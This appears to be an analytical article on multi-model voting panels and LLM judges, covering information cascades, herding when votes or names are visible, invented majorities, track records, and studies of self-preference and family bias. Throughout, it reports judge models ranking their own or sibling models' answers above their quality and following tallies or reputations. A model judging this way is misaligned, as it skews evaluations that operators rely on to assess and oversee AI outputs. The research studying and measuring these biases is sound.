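A member that knows nothing except the verdicts may be right to follow them. Take a question with two equally likely answers and independent members who are each right with probability p. If k others all disagree with one member, the odds that they are right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k-1}$$

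The exponent is k − 1 because the member's own answer cancels one opponent's answer. With p = 0.7, a single opponent is as likely to be right as the member. Two opponents are right 70 percent of the time and three are right 84.5 percent of the time, so the lone member should usually switch.

This argument is weaker when the opponents make the same errors, and Kim and colleagues found that different models often do. If all three opponents always give the same answer, they count as one vote, and the member's answer and theirs are again equally likely to be right. The member should also give the majority less weight when it has information the others lack, such as the result of running the code or a clue only it has seen.

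Switching to the majority's answer can harm the panel even when it is sensible, because the votes of members who switch add no new evidence to the final count. If members vote one after another and can see the running tally, a few early votes may decide the result.

Both conformity and rational use of the verdicts move answers towards the majority, so counting such changes doesn't distinguish them. They differ in whether the member responds to how reliable the majority is. Shu's random verdicts don't test this, because the judges saw them as the verdicts of real colleagues, and it is reasonable to follow colleagues who are usually right.

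A better experiment would show a model the same three opposing answers each time and change only the information about where they came from. The model would be truthfully told in some trials that the three sources work independently and are right on 90 percent of similar questions, in others that they are right only half the time, and in others that two of them copied the third without reading the question. A rational model would switch often in the first case, hardly ever in the second, and count the copied answers as one in the third, while a conforming model would switch about equally often in all three.

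The experiment would also need a condition in which the model answers again without seeing the group's answers, and each option would have to be the majority's answer equally often. Asking the model for a second answer in private would show whether it had changed its answer or only what it told the group.

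## Votes cast with earlier votes, past winners or authors' names in view

Each voter can have good reason to copy the majority, but the copying can still make the result less reliable. This is easiest to see when voters vote one at a time and each sees the earlier votes first.

### How a queue settles on a wrong answer

In a simple model of voting in turn, a question has two equally likely answers, and each voter independently forms a view that is right 70 percent of the time. Each voter sees the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. It votes for whichever answer is more likely given those votes and its own view, and keeps its own view when the evidence is balanced.

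Voting in turn, with earlier votes in view, can lead to what economists call an information cascade. The first voter has only its own view. The second also votes as it thinks, because one opposing vote is not enough to outweigh its own view. If these two votes agree, together they outweigh the third voter's view, so it copies them even when it disagrees. The fourth learns nothing from a copied vote, so it copies the first two for the same reason, as does everyone after it. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third and fourth voters are in the same position as the first and second were.

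Two voters are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A split only postpones the outcome, so the chance that a long queue settles on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09}=\frac{0.09}{0.58}\approx 15.5\%$$

Adding voters to the end of the queue doesn't lower this figure, because they only copy. The copying starts after two votes in 58 percent of queues and within four votes in 82 percent. In a secret vote, by contrast, every extra voter adds information:

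| Voters | Majority right, secret vote | Majority right, earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84.5% |

An unlimited number of voters who vote in turn and see earlier votes are thus about as reliable as five who vote secretly. Showing earlier votes does not reduce accuracy with three voters, or with four if a coin toss settles ties. But it makes the tally misleading even in a small panel, where a 4–0 result is right 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.7 percent after a secret vote.

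For the same reason, a tally of 12 to 0 in such a queue carries only as much evidence as two independent votes, which give odds of 5.4 to 1. A later voter that knows this and is right 90 percent of the time should vote against the queue when the two disagree, because the odds for its own view are 9 to 1. A voter that mistook the tally for 12 independent votes would put the odds at about 26,000 to 1 and abandon almost any view of its own.

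The theory of information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, goes back to two 1992 economics papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, language-model agents that learn in sequence also end up in a cascade. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people judging whether news is true. In its model, people who arrive after a cascade has formed add no independent evidence.

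### Herding among 168,480 agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models herd in practice by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. They tested 13 models separately, giving each copy of a model a different persona. Each copy saw 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend.

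For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without information about the others. Eight groups of 720 agents chose in turn, and each agent saw how many recommendations every song already had. In eight further groups, the titles also appeared in order of popularity. All counts began at zero.

When agents saw the titles in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to the independent agents did in all 13 models. The same was true of 12 models when agents saw only the counts. The groups' choices also differed more from independent choices than people's had in Music Lab. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the difference was about nine times as large with counts alone and four times as large with ordered titles. In 15 of 16 groups of people, later choices moved back towards the songs with the most independent appeal,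 but the models' later choices showed no consistent movement in either direction.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when titles were listed in order of popularity. So the models of late 2026 may be less prone to herding than most of those tested.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to panels. There is no right answer when choosing a song, so herding could not make the agents wrong. Popularity also affected which lyrics an agent read, and herding weakened when Hashemi and colleagues let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. Voters on a panel normally read every candidate answer, so herding should be weaker still among them. The comparison with people is also loose, because the people listened to music and the models read lyrics.

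### Four models that either answer or vote

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answer questions as a panel, and tested letting them see the votes already cast.

At each step, a member either proposes a new answer or votes for an existing one and gives a reason. Members act without waiting for each other. A new answer cancels all the votes, and the other members have to reconsider. Once every member has answered and voted, the answer with the most votes wins, and the order in which the operator listed the models settles ties. The winning member then reads all the answers, votes and reasons, and writes the final reply. By default, members see each other's answers under labels such as "agent1" and cannot see votes until they have cast their own.

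Tian and colleagues compared this panel with each model working alone on expert science questions (GPQA-Diamond), instructions that a program can check (IFEval), and reasoning about stories (MuSR).

| | Panel | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.4% | 84.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 68.2% |
| IFEval | 88.0% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| MuSR | 68.3% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 62.8% |
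| Average | 81.2% | 80.5% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 64.9% |

They checked the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. Against the best single model on each benchmark, the panel's p-values were 0.63, 0.80 and 0.63, so none of the differences was statistically significant. The panel answered three more of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly than Gemini did, and it scored below both Gemini and GPT-5 on MuSR.

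The panel clearly beat Claude on all three benchmarks and Gemini on IFEval, and its lead over Grok on IFEval was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Its practical advantage is that an operator doesn't have to pick a single model, since the best one differed between benchmarks and the operator may not know in advance which to use. That advantage was small here, because GPT-5 by itself came within 0.7 points of the panel's average.

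### Right answers that lost

On GPQA-Diamond, at least one member had the right answer to 95.5 percent of the questions, eight points more than the panel's score. At least one member was right on 16 of the 25 questions the panel got wrong, and at least two were right on five of those 16. Similarly, at least one member was right on 62 percent of the panel's errors on IFEval and 64 percent on MuSR. As in the Colombian law test, some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

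Tian and colleagues describe one such loss. The panel had to work out how many of six stars a spectrograph on a large telescope could detect in a one-hour exposure. The right answer, which Claude gave, was two, because the star Canopus is so bright that it would saturate the detector. The other three members, including Gemini, overlooked this and answered three. The members voted for Gemini's answer, and Tian and colleagues conclude that the panel preferred a fuller but wrong analysis to a correct one.

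The vote they quote complicates this reading, because it praises Gemini's answer for noticing that Canopus would saturate the detector, which by their account only Claude had noticed. The voter seems to have misread the answer or credited it with Claude's point. In any case, three of the four members had answered "three", so a majority vote on their answers would have failed too.

Seeing other answers helped on a question about the distance to a quasar. Claude first calculated 6 billion parsecs. After seeing that two other members had answers of about 6 and 9 billion, it redid the calculation and got the right answer, 8 billion. Three of the four members then chose that answer.

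### Visible votes and visible names

Tian and colleagues then changed the voting rules on GPQA-Diamond, one at a time. In one version, members could see the votes already cast and the reasons for them. In the other, the votes stayed hidden, but members saw the models' real names instead of labels.

| | Default | Votes visible | Names visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer to receive a vote wins | 54.1% | 67.8% | – |
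| GPT-5 votes for its own answer | 81.0% | – | 88.4% |
| GPT-5's answer wins | 29.8% | – | 40.9% |
| Vote ends in a tie | 14.1% | – | 23.2% |

The first answer to receive a vote has an advantage even when votes are hidden, because it already has one of the four votes and is often a good answer. The evidence of herding is that its win rate rose by 13.7 points, or about 27 questions, when votes were visible. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error would be about five points if the two runs were independent. The rise was largest when the first vote went to GPT-5's answer, which won 80 percent of the time with votes visible and 40 percent with votes hidden. For the other three models' answers, the rise was between 9 and 17 points.

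Some members gave the tally as a reason for their vote, with one noting that an answer "has already received the majority of votes". Others may have followed the reasons given with earlier votes, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of the tally. Because members don't wait for each other, visible votes also give the most influence to whichever model votes first, regardless of its accuracy.

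When names were visible, three of the four models voted for themselves more often. This fits with earlier
evidence: *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges score work higher when it is labelled "your own selection", whoever produced it. The number of ties rose from 28 to 46. At least two models had voted for themselves in 43 of the 46, compared with 22 of the 28. GPT-5 won about 22 more questions than before, but the tie-breaking rule may account for some of them. If GPT-5 was early in the operator's list, it would have gained from every extra tie it was part of.

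Tian and colleagues found that visible votes and names change which answer wins, but they report no accuracy for either version, so their results don't show whether the panel gets more questions wrong. In the ideal queue, visible votes don't lower the accuracy of a panel of four. Showing names moved wins from Claude and Grok to GPT-5. Moving wins away from Claude might even have raised accuracy, since it was by far the weakest model on these questions, while Grok alone was as accurate as GPT-5. The stronger reason to hide votes is that a 4–0 result is then better evidence that the answer is right.

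### Invented majorities

Earlier research tested whether LLM judges would choose an answer after being told that most people preferred it. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoBBLEr, a test in which 16 models pick the better of two answers. One part of the test added an invented statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better".

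Ten of the 16 models chose the endorsed answer in more than 70 percent of comparisons, compared with 25 percent expected from random choice under the study's counting method. Human raters chose it 47 percent of the time. GPT-4 never chose it. A judge that ignored the statistic would sometimes have done so, so GPT-4 may have treated the statistic as a trick.

Most of these models are now obsolete, and several had trouble following the instructions. But the first reasoning models showed the effect too. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt included a false claim that most people favoured a wrong answer.

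As with Shu's random verdicts, the judges had no reason to distrust the invented majority, so these tests don't show whether judges would follow a real majority too readily.

### Past winners and reputations

A panel could also show its voters which answer is leading or which model has won most often before. No published experiment seems to measure directly how either kind of information affects the panel's accuracy, though several come close.

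In *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), 100 simulated voters chose among seven parties, saw the result presented as an opinion poll, and voted again. The paper measures how concentrated the votes were using the effective number of candidates, $1/\sum_j f_j^2$, where $f_j$ is candidate j's share of the vote. This number is four when four candidates split the vote equally and about one when a single candidate gets nearly all the votes.

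When one seat was at stake, this number fell after the poll for all four models tested, most for Llama 3.1-8B, from 4.61 to 1.48. That is weak evidence of herding, because the prompt discussed wasted votes and named the likely winner. Under proportional representation, where the prompt named no likely winners, Llama's figure still fell from 4.84 to 2.44. Without a poll, it stayed at about 4 in the second vote.

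Onami and colleagues also shuffled the poll, so that each candidate appeared with another candidate's vote count. With Gemma 4-12B, this spread the votes out more than any other change to the prompt. The voters seem to have weighed the poll against their own preferences, since voters who only copied it would have backed a false leader as readily as the real one. An election has no right answer, so the simulation does not measure accuracy.

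*Who Convinced Whom?* comes closest to testing the effect of a record of success. The experimenters described another agent to a model as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They then gave the model that agent's argument for a different answer and measured the odds of the model switching to it.

Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied those odds by 1.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 for Llama 3.1-8B and 6.7 for Gemma 4-E4B. Changing the status from ordinary person to professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. All three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than an agent with no description. Weighting the record more than the title is sensible, but the records were invented, so the experiment cannot show whether the models weighted them correctly.

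A well-known name can also influence judges as a track record would, even when no record is given. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised a text's scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of the true author. False labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points.

A small experiment in 2026 measured such reputations by having three open models decide whether to accept a piece of code or test it first, changing only the name of the AI model that had supposedly written it. The three models ranked the names differently. Qwen3.6-27B was more willing to accept code under Anthropic's names and most cautious about its own family, while gpt-oss-120b was most lenient towards the names of OpenAI, its developer. With Qwen, an invented name made acceptance more likely when the instructions were in English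 and less likely when they were in Polish. Reactions that depend on the language of the instructions can't reflect much knowledge of which models write good code.

### When a track record is worth using

A good record is still evidence of accuracy. If one member is right 90 percent of the time and the others 70 percent, their votes should not count equally. For independent voters on a two-option question, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. That gives the stronger member a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.85, so it takes three of the others to outvote it.

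This argument requires a record of right answers, and a record of wins is a poor substitute. GPT-5's share of wins rose by 11 points when voters could see names, although its accuracy working alone had not changed. If the panel had then shown those wins to voters on the next question, GPT-5 would have looked better still, and its record would have included any wins that came from its name.

The record also has to be long enough and come from similar questions. After ten questions each, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 20 points, so a score of eight against six is weak evidence that the first model is better. After 100 questions, the standard error is about six points. A record on one kind of question may also carry over poorly to another. In Tian and colleagues' results, Gemini was the best single model on science questions but trailed GPT-5 by 21 points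 on following instructions.

Language models can often tell who is reliable when given a suitable history. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90 percent of the time on exam questions. They are less good at using this knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams did worse than their best member even when told who the expert was, because they sought a compromise between the expert's view and the others'.

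*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested genuine records under favourable conditions. Six agents, all copies of one model, each received one passage, and only two of the passages helped to answer the question. In each round, every agent chose one agent's answer to read and then revised its own. A program scored each choice using the correct answers and kept the scores as a record of which agents were worth consulting. The same two agents held the useful passages throughout, so the record stayed relevant.

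On 40 new questions, agents that started with this record consulted another agent that held useful text more often than agents that started without one, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with Gemma 4-31B. The quality of their final answers was 1.3 points lower with Qwen and 0.2 points higher with Gemma, and both differences are compatible with no effect. In a test with a smaller model, Chu and colleagues made the record misleading by moving the useful passages to agents that had not held them. The record's effect on final answers was then 1.4 points worse than when the passages stayed with the same agents, but the 95 percent interval ran from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better.

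A partner's good record can also lead agents to check its answers less. In the puzzle games of *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), checking an answer cost a coin, and agents checked a partner that had always been right far less often than one with no history. This saves coins, but the agents may miss the reliable partner's mistakes. If the partner failed once early on, the agents kept checking.

It is safest to keep the record of past results in the program that counts the votes, hidden from the voters, so that the program can apply the weights once. If voters see the record and move towards the favourite, and the program also gives the favourite's vote extra weight, the same evidence counts several times. The gain from weighting may be small. In Kohli's panel, weighting judges by their known accuracy added at most 0.2 points to a plain majority vote. The gain should be larger when one member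 is much more accurate than the rest.

A record can also save money without affecting the result. *EMS* (2026) ranks the models by score, asks them one after another, and stops once it has a majority. In a panel of nine, it can stop as soon as five members agree, because the other four could no longer change the outcome. As long as no member sees the earlier votes, the order affects only how many models are queried.

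## Models that favour their own answers and style

Hiding votes and names does not stop a model from favouring its own answer when it judges the whole set of answers. Self-preference means rating one's own answer higher than its quality warrants. A judge that always chooses its own answer shows no self-preference if that answer is the best each time, so measuring the bias requires an outside estimate of quality. This estimate can come from an answer key, human ratings, or other judges that read the same text.

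### Three measures

The simplest measure is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a rival's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) call this the own-answer win rate. Suppose J models each answer Q questions, and each then ranks all J answers to every question. Let $r_{kqj}$ be the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer to question q, where 1 is the best rank. The own-answer win rate of model j is

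$$P_j=\frac{1}{Q(J-1)}\sum_{q}\sum_{m\neq j}\mathbb{1}\,[\,r_{jqj}<r_{jqm}\,]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A strong model will have a high win rate without any bias, and a weak model may have a low one while badly overrating itself.

Ansari and colleagues therefore rely mainly on answer rank bias, which keeps the text the same and changes only the judge. It is the average rank that outside judges give an answer, minus the rank that its author gives it:

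$$D_{jq}=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kqj}\;-\;r_{jqj}$$

In the earlier question about the price of a coat, North and East both ranked their own answer first, so each has a win rate of 100 percent. The other three members gave North's correct answer an average rank of 1.67 and East's wrong answer an average rank of 4. North's bias is therefore 0.67 places and East's is 3.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare answers of equal quality instead. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. The model under test sees its own answer next to an equal one, once in each order, and ρ is the share of these pairs in which it picks its own answer both times. It also compares equal answers by two other models, one of which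 the program has designated as the target. The share of those pairs in which it picks the target both times is $\rho^{\text{null}}$, and the bias index is

$$\beta=\rho-\rho^{\text{null}}$$

The baseline is necessary because many judges change their choice when the order changes, which lowers ρ for reasons unrelated to authorship. It can't remove general preferences for a particular style or length, although Yang and colleagues also intend it to. Their formula counts each pair twice, with each answer as the target once, so $\rho^{\text{null}}$ is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that favours bullet points and also writes in bullet points will still get a positive β.

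### Eight models and 620 medical questions

Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answer 620 questions that practising doctors in the United States had asked on a medical search platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which appeared in random order and without model names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

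The win rates and biases below are the published ones, and the two columns of average ranks follow from them.

| Judge | Own-answer win rate | Average rank from itself | Average rank from others | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
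| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the clearest self-preference, since it usually ranked its own answers first or second while the other judges ranked them in the middle. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4 percent of its rivals, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Its bias of 0.97 is close to the highest it could have reached, because no answer can rank above first.

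The evidence about the two Qwen models is weaker. Ansari and colleagues present their results as proof that weak models overrate themselves too, but careless ranking could produce the same gap. A judge that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5. Qwen 3.8 27B would then appear to favour itself by 2.5 places, and Opus to mark itself down by 2.5. Careless ranking can't explain the bias of Opus or GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers ranked above the middle, because it would make them appear to underrate themselves.

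Comparing raw scores would have been misleading because Terra is a strict marker. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, and it marked other models' answers down by even more.

All of these comparisons use the other judges as the standard, because the physicians' review was incomplete when the paper appeared. Those judges are also biased. In a ranking without ties, a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, which makes the measured average bias about a seventh too large. Correcting for this reduces the average bias from 1.22 to about 1.07 places.

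The models also took part in 200 simulated consultations with a patient, played by another model. The average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on how much of the conversation the judges saw. The own-answer win rate can be unreliable. For Qwen 3.5 122B, it was 72.6 percent when judges saw only the first two turns and ranked the model best overall, but 29.9 percent after eight turns, when they ranked it last. Its answer rank bias was positive at both points.

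### Longer answers

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places better on single questions and 1.66 to 3.00 places better in the consultations. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, so this preference may not be entirely bias.

If all judges prefer longer answers equally, that preference cannot produce answer rank bias, because the author and the outside judges rank the same text. Length could matter if models favoured their own longer answers more than the other judges did. In the consultations, doubling the length was associated with 0.24 to 0.33 places more self-preference, but on single questions it was associated with 0.54 places less, so length does not explain the bias in general.

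### Models that mark themselves down

Yang and colleagues found much more mixed results. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a shower head, and then judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed almost no bias either way.

| Model | Chose own answer in both orders | Baseline | Bias index β |
|---|---|---|---|
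| LongCat-Flash-Chat (highest) | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (lowest) | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Llama almost always changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. It therefore showed hardly any preference between them, and its score near zero is not a sign of fairness. Yang and colleagues checked for this by giving each model pairs of answers whose quality scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the 20 models, including Llama, picked the better answer less than 80 percent of the time. Of the other 13, six had a β above 0.08, four had one below −0.08, and three were in between.

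Models that wrote better answers were not consistently less biased. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 had very different bias scores, so an operator would have to measure the bias again after every update.

The negative scores are reliable only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged quality correctly. If those two overrate Claude's writing, some of the "equal" answers next to Claude's were actually better, and Claude was right to choose them. The scoring has some support from three human experts, who agreed with it about which answers were equal on 79.8 percent of pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart. However, an error that consistently favoured one model would still affect its β directly.

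In the medical study, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 both favoured themselves. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, tasks and measures. Neither supports a general statement about one company's models.

### Favouring relatives

Models may also favour answers by other models from the same family. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* with 12 models that can read images. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs and scored all the captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without. This gave about 1.3 million scores.

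To separate preference from quality, Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a table with one row per caption author and one column per judge. They rescaled each column to remove differences in how strictly the judges scored, then rescaled each row so that each entry shows how far one judge's score for an author lies from the other judges' scores, in standard deviations. All 12 models had a positive rescaled score for their own captions, with and without the human references. With references, these scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B.

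These figures show how unusual each judge's rating of itself was, but not how many points the judge added. With 12 judges, the highest possible figure is about 3.3. InternVL could come close to that by giving itself a small bonus if the other judges gave its captions very similar ratings.

Four of the models build on Qwen language models. Nine of their 12 scores for one another were positive, the second-highest count among all possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors. Both reuse parts of its training data, and one also reuses a component of the model. Some unrelated pairs, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, also favoured each other.

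In the medical study, judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes the author's own ranking, so it doesn't directly show what the author's sibling did, but the sibling's effect can be estimated by combining it with the study's original measure. If a is the author's bonus and s the sibling's, both relative to judges from other families, the family average gives (a + s)/2 = 1.27. The original measure gives a − s/7 = 1.22, because the sibling is one of its seven outside judges. Together these give about 1.39 places for the author and 1.16 for its sibling, so on average a sibling favoured an answer nearly as much as the author did.

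In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the related model GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth. This single case could be an honest disagreement about quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) has a stronger design because it compares each judge with human labels and with six control judges, in several languages. Even with these controls, most judges favoured answers by the same model or a related one.

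### Two tests with little self-preference

The bias does not appear in every study. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), three models judged whether responses to prompts involving risks to children were acceptable, including some responses the judges had written themselves. The failure rates under each judge showed no strong pattern of leniency towards models from its own family.

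The odds of a failing verdict were about 30 percent lower when judge and author came from the same model family, according to a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts that adjusted for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. A response with a 30 percent chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have a 23 percent chance under a related one. This effect was too small to change how the models compared overall.

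*DistressBench* (2026) tested how well 25 models support people in a crisis, using three models as judges. Llama 4 Maverick scored all the models generously, which at first made it seem to favour itself, but it ranked itself last. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each model's quality, all three judges' scores for their own model family were within 0.012 of the values predicted from the other scores, less than the typical deviation of 0.016.

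Both tests have judges score responses for safety or support, whereas the medical judges had to rank eight mostly competent answers in strict order. A preference too slight to change a safety verdict can still decide which of two good answers ranks higher. This may explain why the bias was weaker in these two tests, though no experiment has directly compared scoring with ranking.

### Machine-written and human-written text

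Models also tend to prefer machine-written text to human-written text. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between two product advertisements, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 87 to 88 percent of the time. A small group of research assistants, who did not know which was which, preferred the machine-written version 28 percent of the time.

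The gap between GPT-4 and human readers was smaller for abstracts of scientific papers. GPT-4 chose the paper whose abstract it had written 77 percent of the time, and human readers preferred GPT-4's abstract 60 percent of the time, so part of GPT-4's preference may reflect better writing. The models tested are now obsolete. GPT-4 also picked whichever advertisement came first about three quarters of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, but a strong tendency to pick the first item can still hide part of a preference.

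Other models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions as much as GPT-4 did. GPT-3.5 chose them 89 to 90 percent of the time, and Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B 95 to 96 percent. Much of a model's apparent preference for its own text may therefore be a preference that many models share. When a panel judges both human and machine answers, adding judges from other companies won't necessarily prevent bias against the human answers.

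### Three possible causes

One explanation is that models recognise their own writing and favour it. Ansari and colleagues trace the idea to Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who showed that LLM judges can do this on general tasks such as summarising news. If recognition were the main cause, telling judges who wrote each answer should strengthen the bias, at least where they had been unsure. In the medical study, showing names slightly weakened it, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. This doesn't rule out recognition, since names would add nothing if the judges already recognised their own answers. The sibling model's bonus of 1.16 places is harder to explain by self-recognition, though a judge might recognise the family's style.

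Another explanation is that judges like text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text of T tokens is to a model, based on the probability p that the model gives each token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A model writes by picking tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity for that model. According to Ansari and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than human raters did.

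A preference for predictable text would explain why the bias persists when the models that wrote the answers are not named, and why it extends to related models, which assign similar probabilities to text. Koyama and colleagues propose the same explanation for image captions but did not measure perplexity to test it. This preference does not explain why nine of Yang and colleagues' 20 models marked their own answers down. Either something else outweighed it in those models, such as training to be self-critical, or the two outside judges overrated those models' answers.

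A third possibility is that the judge repeats the mistake that produced the answer. A model that treats equal percentages as cancelling out will answer 48 dollars for the coat, and will also approve 48 when it checks the answers. This can happen even if it doesn't recognise its own text or favour its own style. Koyama and colleagues give a likely example. Gemini 2.5 Pro described stacked wood in a photograph as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not there. It then gave this caption full marks, 0.24 above its average for its own captions, while most other judges scored it below their averages. A preference for its own wording could have produced the same score, so the example doesn't prove that the model repeated its mistake when judging.

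None of these experiments separates the third cause from the other two. An experiment could do so by showing a judge its own wrong answer next to another model's answer with the same mistake. A judge that only repeats its errors should accept both equally, so any preference would have to come from recognition or style. The distinction matters for a panel because rewording an answer might remove a preference for style but would leave the mistake in place.

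### What self-votes do to the count

Suppose four models give four different answers and then vote. The author of the best answer votes for it. Each of the other three votes for its own answer 80 percent of the time and for the best one otherwise. For a strict majority of three votes, the best answer needs at least two of those three members:

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104$$

For a plurality it needs only one of them, because every other answer then has at most one vote:

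$$1-0.8^3=0.488$$

In this example, the best answer wins a strict majority 10.4 percent of the time and a plurality 48.8 percent of the time. In the remaining 51.2 percent, every answer gets one vote. None of the worse answers can win outright, so self-voting mainly causes ties, and the result then depends on the tie-breaking rule. Breaking ties at random raises the best answer's share of wins to 61.6 percent. If the three members voted for themselves only half the time, the best answer would win a strict majority 50 percent of the time and a plurality 87.5 percent of the time.

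Rankings are less fragile than single votes. A judge's bias of D places changes an answer's average rank across J judges by only D/J. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places improved its overall average by 0.37. Leaving out every model's ranking of itself would change the final order only by moving Claude Sonnet 5 ahead of Sol. A single biased ranking has more weight in a panel of three or four judges.

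If two members choose option B on a multiple-choice question, each may then vote for B because it judges B correct, not because B was its own answer. If every member votes for its first choice, the count is the same as a majority vote on independent answers. The high rates of self-voting that Tian and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, are therefore not in themselves evidence of self-preference. With long written answers, however, two correct members may each vote for their own text and split the support for the same conclusion.

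### Hiding names and shuffling the order

*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of names with 12 models. The models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored every answer from 1 to 10 under three conditions: random order with names, fixed order without names, and random order without names.

Showing model names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so hiding them protects a panel from the effects of reputation. But with names hidden and the order random, most models still scored their own answers higher than their peers did, although for several the gap was near zero or negative. The gap also depends on how strictly each model judges. In the medical study, hiding names did not reduce self-preference.

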